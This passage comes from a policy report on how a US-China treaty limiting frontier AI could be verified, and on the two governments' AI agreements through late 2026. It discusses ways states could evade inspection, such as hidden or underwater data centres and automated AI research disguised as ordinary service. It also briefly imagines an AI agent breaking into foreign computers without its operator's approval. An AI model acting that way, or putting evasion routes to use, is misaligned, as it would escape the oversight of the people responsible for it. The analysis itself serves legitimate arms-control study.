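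| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Distinctive cooling equipment, unless someone disguises it | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months |

A hidden site too small for satellites to identify could exceed the limit in less than two weeks. A higher limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would be easier to enforce, because a run on 10,000 chips would take more than three years to reach it, but it would also permit much more capable models.

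Electricity records can help identify data centres, which use power steadily day and night, while most businesses do not. But factories, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines can also have steady loads, and a cheating government could withhold or falsify the records. Aircraft can take more detailed pictures than satellites, but only if the host country lets them in. A state might also try to hide chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal such a site, and notes that it is unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a leading model.

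Koopmanschap and Barten think that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, an agreement would fail first at hidden sites. Inspectors can keep monitoring the chips they have already found, no matter how few a violation requires.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to establish what the chips are doing without copying the models or data. One method would work like this:

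1. The operator declares each job, such as answering customers' questions or training a small model, and keeps the code and data.
2. A device that both states have examined records the data passing between the chips. It can store a short digital fingerprint of the data instead of the data itself.
3. Inspectors choose some jobs at random, and the operator runs them again on a small cluster that both sides trust.
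4. The inspectors check that the results match the original fingerprints.
5. Power meters show roughly how much computing took place, so inspectors can look for work that the operator did not declare.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording only the traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The operator must later show that its declared jobs would have produced exactly that traffic. This avoids installing a trusted device in every server, but it cannot detect undeclared data centres.

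States could also restrict what the chips can do. Training a large model requires very fast connections between chips, while a finished model can usually run with much slower ones. Slower network cables could therefore make large training runs impractical while still allowing a data centre to serve customers. A change in training methods could weaken this limit, which is one reason the draft treaty restricts research into training across scattered sites.

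Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to check compliance. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on external devices that monitor network traffic or power use, and three on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. The methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, but the technical ones remain open to evasion until engineers have built and tested them much more thoroughly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip features that could resist a capable government. They think engineers could adapt existing chips in one to two years if inspectors were already tracking those chips.

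Governments would not have to wait for this technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that physical access can often substitute for it. Inspectors could stay in data centres permanently, as American regulators do in nuclear power plants, or install cameras and seals. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. If nothing else worked, inspectors could make sure the chips stayed switched off. But Coe and Vaynman expect rivals to refuse such access, so better technology matters mainly because it could let inspectors check compliance while learning less about everything else.

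### Informants

A secret AI project needs people to build the data centre, run the chips and do the research, and any of them might report it. The draft treaty would protect whistleblowers from punishment and offer asylum to them and their families. States could also pay whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

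The more people know about a project, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others, a project with 200 people has an 87 per cent chance of exposure, while one with 20 people has an 18 per cent chance. The real chances are lower because a government would choose loyal staff and watch them closely. Informants may be easier to recruit in the United States than in China, so Washington might value this check less than Beijing would.

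*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to enforce limits on research, including interviews with scientists, auditors inside companies, and AI systems that read a company's code and report only possible violations. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so inspectors could keep track of many of them. Making the research illegal would also discourage people from doing it. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to 1 to 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

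### What limits on compute miss

AI models can improve without more compute. According to a study that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. A fixed compute limit would therefore permit more dangerous models every year unless the states kept lowering it or stopped the research behind these gains.

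Stopping the research is difficult because much of it begins with small experiments. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the new methods in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips. The draft treaty would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to find out which ideas were useful.

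Hidden sites may also be more useful than their size suggests. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes and Parrack's estimate suggests, a hidden site with 1 per cent of a leading laboratory's research compute could do research at a tenth of the laboratory's speed, provided it had equally good models and researchers.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, is another loophole, because a FLOP limit counts only the compute used in the new training run. It helps a Laggard more than a Leader, as long as the Laggard can get answers from the Leader's models. In Gan's main example, the spread of the Leader's ideas and methods closes about a tenth of the capability gap each month, although nobody has measured how much distillation contributes. Developers can also download many powerful models whose weights are already public, and no treaty could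 recall every copy. The draft's lower limit on further training is meant to prevent large improvements to these models, but small ones would remain legal and hard to detect.

The most serious gap may be research that AI systems do themselves. From outside, a data centre where thousands of copies of a model are designing a better model can look like one answering customers' questions. Scher and colleagues admit that inspectors could detect the training of a new model much more easily than dangerous work by an existing one. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable of much dangerous research. Less than a year later, Scher expected AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. Inspectors would then have to examine what the models were working on, which could expose the secrets of every customer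 using the same machines. AI systems doing research would be easier to monitor than human researchers in one respect, because constant monitoring of software raises fewer legal and moral objections.

Automated research would also leave less time to respond. In Gan's main example, a leading laboratory working at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that automates the engineering of AI models to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. The second half of that progress takes about three months, roughly the interval between updates to the draft treaty's chip registers.

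## What have the United States and China agreed about AI so far?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, set up a line for warning each other about AI incidents, and keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They have not agreed to limit what either side develops, so neither has had to allow inspections of its data centres. The table sorts the public record by what each item requires of the two governments.

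| Date | What they agreed | Type | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | To hold government talks on AI | Communication | One round, in May 2024 |
| March and July 2024 | Two UN resolutions on civilian AI, which both co-sponsored | General principles, with a weak rule on use in the first | Recommendations without legal force |
| August 2024 | To hold a second round of talks | Communication | Never held under President Biden |
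| November 2024 | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Rule on use | A political commitment |
| May 2026 | To hold government talks on AI again | Communication | Led to talks in New York in September |
| September 2026 | A regular AI dialogue | Communication | Session due in November; no public sign that it took place |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Communication | Still in preparation on 10 November |
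| September 2026 | To conclude a memorandum on military crises | Communication | No public sign of a signature |
| November 2026 | People should be involved in major military action that uses AI | Rule on use | American account only; absent from China's readout |

### Talks under Biden

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. They also agreed to restore military contacts, which China had cut in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

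American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for a single day of AI talks that had taken six months to arrange. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says they treated the talks as a matter of national security and technology governance. Chinese officials seemed to view the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology.

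Both governments called the meeting "constructive", according to Xu and Yang's (2024) *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* in the state newspaper China Daily. An article in the newsletter Geopolitechs called it "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", because the two sides agreed only that AI brings risks and opportunities and needs global governance. In August, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, met in Beijing and agreed to hold a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The second round had not taken place when Biden left office the following January.

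#### Two resolutions at the United Nations

Cooperation was easier at the UN General Assembly, where neither government had to concede anything to the other. On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote, and China co-sponsored it. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity.

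The American resolution asks states not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. This is a weak restriction on use, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding and the text covers only civilian AI. The Chinese resolution is about access to the technology. Each government won the other's support for a resolution on its preferred theme, and neither had to change what its laboratories or armed forces were doing.

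#### Human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi reached their most specific agreement on AI at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and wanted to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The commitment covers only the last step in responding to a possible nuclear attack. Satellites and radars detect the possible attack, analysts judge whether it is real, officers prepare a list of responses, and a leader chooses one. A government could use AI in every step before the leader's choice without breaking the commitment. A president with ten minutes to decide might then depend entirely on a computer's assessment that missiles were on the way. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS) considers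 a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and suggests that the two countries look for red lines they can both accept.

Neither side gave up much in Lima. The United States, Britain and France had made the same promise in 2022, and no nuclear-armed government is known to want a machine that can start a nuclear war by itself. The two sides also could not check each other's compliance, because launch procedures are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. The statement is still useful as a public standard that other nuclear powers could adopt, as Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua has proposed.

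### A year of trade talks, then a new dialogue

Official AI talks lapsed in 2025, Donald Trump's first year back in office, while the two governments fought and then suspended a trade war. Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) describes the outcome as a trade and economic deal, with Chinese commitments on fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and ending retaliation against American chip companies. China's account described AI as a promising area for cooperation, but the leaders scheduled no talks on it.

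Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026, on the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. AI came up only lightly, and neither government's readout mentioned the wider competition over technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. A few days later, on 19 May, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The summit also produced a new phrase for the relationship as a whole, "constructive strategic stability" (discussed in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026)).

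News of the planned talks came out in July. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for them because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after Beijing formed AI partnerships with 28 countries that month. An offer to talk can therefore look like weakness even when it comes from the Leader. The commentators do not speak for Xi, though, and Beijing still accepted the offer.

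#### The American proposal

On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent suggested each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a way to communicate, not a treaty. Nikkei had earlier reported that the Americans also planned to raise cyberattacks that use AI and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

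Greer said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not negotiable. Beijing has sought to reopen these controls more consistently than any other issue, so the United States was asking China to accept a warning system without easing its access to compute in return. China's negotiators did not respond publicly that day. Li called the talks "not bad", and the official Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described candid and constructive exchanges but did not mention the proposal.

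The United States, which is ahead in AI, made the proposal, and China, which is behind, agreed within the week. But the proposal required so little of either side that China's agreement is almost no evidence of how it would respond to a request to slow down.

### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments did not publish a joint text. The White House published the American version, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the evening of 25 September. Xinhua published the Chinese version, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both. AI is the seventh of the eight items in the Chinese version.

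| Subject | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "super intelligence", or SI | "AI" |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same words, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | They agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |

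The sentences match so closely that officials must have negotiated them together. The verbs differ slightly, so the dialogue already exists in the American version, while in the Chinese version the two sides have agreed to create it. Both call the November session the "next" exchange, which implies that the New York talks were the first.

The American and Chinese texts differ most visibly in what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has told his administration to use "super intelligence" instead. The White House says both leaders agreed to this, but the Chinese government did not adopt the term in its own text. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future AI far more capable than people, while the White House now uses it for any AI. If someone later read the American text in the researchers' sense, the channel would cover no system that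 either country has yet released. The Chinese wording rules out that reading, and neither government has shown any sign of intending it.

The two texts oblige the governments only to talk and set up an incident channel. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wanted to keep their obligations that limited. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Kratsios wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

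In Beijing on 28 September, a foreign journalist suggested to Guo that the new arrangement looked more like the American approach than the Chinese one. China had argued for broad international rules, including ethical guidelines and human control, while Washington had wanted something limited to safety and warnings. Guo did not dispute this. He said that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to the United States directly (Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026)). The two governments therefore agree on having a direct channel but not on whether it should lead to anything broader.

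### What counts as an incident?

The September texts contain no definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted for the news site Axios that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. At least five quite different events could qualify:

- Criminals use an AI model to attack a power grid or a bank in the other country.
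- An AI agent breaks into foreign computers without its operator's approval.
- A military AI system malfunctions near the other side's forces.
- Someone steals the weights of a powerful model.
- A laboratory finds in private testing that its new model can do something dangerous.

In the first three, the other country is likely to notice something and may misread it, so both sides gain from an early explanation. The last two would stay secret unless the government involved chose to reveal them. They also matter most for mutual restraint, because they show how far a rival has got and how well it controls what it has built. Bessent's proposal in New York would cover them only if a government judged its own secret to be a national security event that it ought to share.

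Bessent gave more detail on 10 November at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said that Trump had ordered the new dialogue, that it should protect both countries from AI risks and misunderstandings, and that Washington and Beijing were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents (Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026)). According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would also share testing methods. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) adds that they would discuss how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep them under human oversight. Agreement on how to test models would be a first step towards the common safety tests that some researchers propose.

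A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Treasury has led the talks for the United States, though it runs neither the country's cyber defences nor its military command. A warning could come at any hour, and someone would need the authority to receive it and the knowledge to judge it.

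Older agreements on nuclear accidents are more precise. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of one of their nuclear weapons. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments negotiated a convention on nuclear accidents that lists the facilities it covers and what a state must report, including the time, place and likely cause. A serious AI incident is harder to define, because nobody has a measure of severity comparable to a radiation reading.

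#### Why a government might stay silent

A working line does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Suppose an American AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese electricity company. If Washington says nothing, there is a 30 per cent chance that Beijing will take this for a deliberate attack, which would do the United States 100 units of harm. A warning that cuts the chance to 10 per cent reduces the expected harm by 20 units. If the embarrassment and the disclosure of secrets do only 15 units of harm, Washington will send the warning.

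Beijing may doubt the warning, because a state that had attacked on purpose would also call the attack an accident. If the warning cuts the chance of a misreading only to 20 per cent, it is worth 10, which is too little for Washington to send it. So the channel works best between governments that already partly trust each other. They could make warnings more credible by reporting small incidents first, when little is at stake and the other side can check the facts.

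### How earlier crisis lines worked

Some commentators have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The line between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 as a teleprinter link, with operators on duty day and night who exchanged regular test messages. The two leaders first used it in a crisis during the Six-Day War in June 1967, to explain their intentions and the movements of their fleets.

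American and Chinese leaders have had a direct line since 1998, but its record is poor. In May 1999, during NATO's war with Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. President Bill Clinton said it was a mistake and tried to call Jiang Zemin, who did not take a call from him for about a week. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island, killing the fighter pilot. The American ambassador in Beijing spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official who would speak to him.

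The two defence ministries opened a separate line in 2008. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart the same day, and Beijing refused. Beijing had also cancelled meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan six months earlier. Officers from both navies and air forces discuss safety at sea under that agreement, which dates from 1998.

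Contact between the two armed forces has helped at least once. In October 2020, US intelligence suggested that Chinese commanders feared an American attack around the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called General Li Zuocheng to say that none was coming, and called him again in January 2021 after the riot at the US Capitol. Milley later defended both calls before the Senate. The Americans wanted to reassure the Chinese, who wanted to listen, and no public quarrel prevented the calls.

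American specialists commonly give two explanations for the unanswered calls. One is that Chinese officials cannot speak until the top leadership has settled on a position, which takes hours or days. That delay would be a serious problem in a cyber incident that spreads within minutes. The other is that Beijing objects to American patrols near its coast and does not want to make them safer. This reason applies less to AI, because an accident in either country could harm both, but a dispute over Taiwan could still lead Beijing to close the AI channel along with the others.

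In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren take the maritime agreement as a model for AI. They argue that such talks last when officials meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and see practical value in them. The maritime meetings resumed in 2024, so they have outlived several crises, but this doesn't show that they work during one.

A 2015 agreement on hacking is closer in subject to AI. Xi and President Barack Obama promised that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies, and they set up a regular dialogue with a hotline. Security firms saw fewer Chinese break-ins for a while, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Unlike the September 2026 arrangement, the 2015 deal combined a hotline with a rule on how the technology could be used, but the rule still weakened once relations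 worsened.

### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on advanced chips.

Bessent, who had travelled with Trump, described an agreement on military AI in a television interview the next day. He gave more than one version of it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He first said that people "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and in the same sentence that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a person involved.

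These versions would have very different effects. A rule for every military decision would cover a drone that picks its own target or a missile battery that fires at incoming rockets, where a human check can take longer than the attack. A rule for major operations would change almost nothing, since it is hard to imagine either government letting software start a war. The word "involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used about nuclear weapons, because an officer who approves a computer's plan in ten seconds would still count as involved.

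China's official account contains no such agreement. According to *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), the Chinese-language version from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. 杨 and 王 also report that Trump wanted more cooperation in farm products, energy and "super intelligence", the only place where the Chinese text uses his term. Xi's words do not mention weapons, and they repeat a formula from the Global AI Governance Initiative he launched in October 2023 rather than making a new offer.

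Together, the two accounts show at most that both leaders spoke well of AI cooperation. The Chinese readout may have left out a point that the leaders discussed, as readouts often do, and Beijing does not appear to have denied Bessent's version. But a rule that only one party has announced cannot yet count as agreed. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the rule would work.

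#### The "minimum guardrails"

A second claim about Shenzhen has weaker support. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported on the day of the meeting that the two leaders had agreed to establish such guardrails for AI safety. It cited no official document or speaker for the phrase, which does not appear in the Chinese readout. It also reported that the leaders had agreed to maintain a tariff truce, but Reuters later wrote that the truce was still unsettled. Reuters' summary of Bessent's remarks does mention unspecified "other safeguards" alongside human involvement, so "minimum guardrails" may be a loose description of the same conversation. The current evidence is too weak to treat it as a separate agreement.

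The leaders agreed to have the two sides draw up one document, an action plan for "strategic stability" between them, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The plan could include AI, though the Chinese text does not say so. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used the regional summit to oppose global rules that might constrain AI.

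### After Shenzhen

By 5 December, neither government appeared to have announced that the dialogue's November session had taken place. Beijing had been vague about it from the start. When a journalist asked on 8 October for a date and the rank of the participants, the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning suggested asking the department responsible (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*). Officials may have met quietly in Shenzhen, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the session. If no session took place in November, the dialogue missed its first deadline within ten weeks of its creation.

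The state of the incident channel is equally unclear. On 10 November Bessent described it as something the two governments were still setting up, and no test, first message or opening date has been publicly reported since. A secure line can exist without publicity, but part of its value lies in each side knowing exactly whom to call, and a public announcement would have few drawbacks.

Trump and Xi are due to meet in mid-December, for the fourth time this year, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies at Trump's golf resort in Miami. According to Reuters, they will apparently have to finalise tariff cuts there on about $30 billion of goods from each country and decide what happens to the truce. Washington has asked the G20 to leave AI ungoverned, so a multilateral agreement there is very unlikely. The two leaders could still improve communication by announcing a date for the dialogue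 or opening the channel, or set a rule on the use of AI by putting Bessent's military rule in writing.

The September agreement on military crises may be more useful in an emergency than the AI dialogue, because the two countries' armed forces would probably be the first to deal with an accident involving military AI. They agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, sees such working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability last beyond the personal relationship between Trump and Xi (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

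### Did unofficial talks shape any of this?

Scientists, scholars and retired officials from the two countries have discussed AI for longer than their governments have. Diplomats call these unofficial meetings Track II, and official talks Track I. Participants can explore ideas without committing their governments, and some later return to government or advise officials.

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began a series on AI and national security in 2019, five years before the Lima statement, and it covered military AI. In March 2024, a group including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI. Under these, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, and none should help design weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, delegates to a dialogue on the digital economy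 agreed that AI poses systemic risks no country can manage alone, according to the consensus text from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR 2025). Trump and Xi met in South Korea on the dialogue's last day and agreed on trade.

Some later official steps resemble unofficial proposals. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that the two countries regularly exchange information about risks, without either side giving anything up. It recommends keeping export controls separate and leaving any red lines until there is more trust. The September agreement follows that pattern closely. Around the time of the May summit, a Tsinghua scholar called a sweeping framework unrealistic and listed a communication mechanism for AI incidents among the narrower steps worth trying. Bessent proposed such a mechanism four months later.

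The resemblance is weak evidence that the unofficial dialogues influenced the agreements. Governments have used hotlines since 1963 and had little need for scholars to suggest another. The United States also had its own reason to keep chips out of the talks, and it had adopted the nuclear commitment as national policy before asking China to share it. No official on either side appears to have publicly credited an unofficial dialogue with any of the agreements. The stronger argument for these meetings is that they kept people talking in 2025, when the official AI dialogue had stopped, and gave both sides a vocabulary for resuming it.

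Unofficial groups have also proposed more than their governments have agreed to. Tsinghua CISS suggests that the two countries start with misuse by criminals and terrorists, then name the kinds of critical infrastructure that AI-enabled attacks should spare and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities. These proposals would restrict how AI is used, and neither government has publicly taken them up. The scientists' red line against AI that improves itself without approval would limit development, and no official American or Chinese text from their bilateral meetings includes anything similar.

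## Has either government offered to slow AI down?

Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered to slow its AI development, even on condition that the other does the same. American officials say they cannot slow down because China would not. Chinese officials want AI to stay under human control but have not said how fast it should advance. The most direct calls for a slowdown in 2026 came from the American companies that are ahead in the race.

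### The American position

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has explained the American position more often than anyone else. In May 2026 he said it was "of utmost importance" to keep the American lead, and that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of that lead (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). In June he said America's biggest AI risk was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). On 8 September he said the United States could not pause because the Chinese would not. That same week he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, 2026).

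These remarks contain three claims: losing would be disastrous, a lead gives Washington influence over Beijing, and China would not stop if America did. A Chinese offer to pause would answer only the third. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) considers both possibilities, that Chinese cooperation would change Bessent's mind and that it would not. Someone who holds all three views would still refuse a pause that let China catch up, but could accept a freeze that preserved the American lead.

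At the Asia-Pacific summit on 19 November, President Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he also said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management, EconoTimes reported. His objection to global regulation does not rule out a deal between two countries. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said a future dialogue with China could cover how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). But the dialogue he described in November involves no commitment to slow development, as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out.

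Washington has already held back American models without waiting for China. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and the company could comply only by switching them off for everyone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. Customers lost access for several weeks. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. The Center for American Progress calls this, in effect, a secret licensing system and notes that it exempts Chinese open-weight models. The delays affected customers more than research, so they probably did little to reduce the real American lead, but they show that the administration will accept some commercial losses for security.

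#### Is a lead the best protection?

The argument for staying ahead is that a lead gives the leading country time to be careful. If the United States is eight months ahead and needs six extra months to make a dangerous model safe, it can take them and still finish first. If it needs five years, no realistic lead is long enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and therefore probably a deal with China.

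The think tank IFP recommends that the United States prepare for both cases by extending its lead, investing in resilience and keeping open the option of international cooperation on automated AI research. But some ways of extending the lead, such as tighter chip controls, may make China less willing to cooperate. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, supports IFP's proposals and compares AI development to a car with an accelerator and no brake. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be subject to any limits on AI development.

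### What China has asked for

Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for AI to remain under human control, including at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. The Center for American Progress describes the organization as Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. At the launch, Xi spoke about openness, which most listeners took to mean open-weight models, and about risk. Some experts took his remarks on risk as a hint that China might restrict its own open-weight models if they caused security problems. In another speech in Shanghai, on 17 July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes.

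Human control and slower development are different goals. A government can insist that people must be able to stop an AI system while building more powerful ones as fast as it can. The Chinese word usually translated as "controllable", *kekong*, is also ambiguous. In the common policy phrase *zizhu kekong*, it means that China controls a technology without depending on foreign suppliers, and that goal is a reason to develop faster.

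China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures. No request to develop AI more slowly appears in the initiative's Chinese text, in the Chinese account of Xi's meeting with Trump in Shenzhen, or in the passages of Xi's speech at the new organisation's launch that have circulated in English.

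#### Two principles before the September talks

At about the beginning of September 2026, the state broadcaster China Central Television (CCTV) published a post that many observers took as Beijing's conditions for the coming talks. It attacked Anthropic and set out two principles, which the Center for American Progress quotes in translation:

- The two countries should distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition.
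- Before asking China to accept rules, the United States should prove that they work equally well against its own companies. For example, it could investigate those companies and have outsiders audit them.

The post also raised "joint testing and possible regulation" of AI capabilities that could cause serious harm. This appears to be the closest a Chinese state outlet has come to suggesting a limit on development. If the two countries agreed to stop training a model once a joint test showed it was dangerous, they would have a conditional pause. But "regulation" could equally mean rules on releasing models, and a broadcaster's post is not an offer from the government.

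The Center for American Progress argues that the United States already does most of what the second principle requires. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028, and federal rules restrict American models more than Chinese ones. The argument is only partly convincing because the federal rules are secret and the audits are more than a year away.

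The first principle would be harder to apply. A model that finds software flaws is both a commercial product and a possible weapon, so each government could classify it as whichever suited its interests. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has pointed out that Chinese writers use many different definitions of "loss of control". The two governments could therefore agree to prevent it while meaning different things.

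### The companies ask for a brake

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 names, and Willison gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace that research.

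The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, name China or say what the tools should be. Fortune calls the wording careful and slightly vague. That wording let people who disagree about whether AI should slow down now sign the same letter, so the number of signatures is not evidence of support for any particular limit.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma, but some of the signatories' comments fit a stag hunt better. Leo Gao of OpenAI, for example, wrote that going slower would help but that nobody is willing to stop alone. If the problem is a stag hunt, trustworthy verification might be enough to solve it.

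#### What OpenAI and Anthropic say

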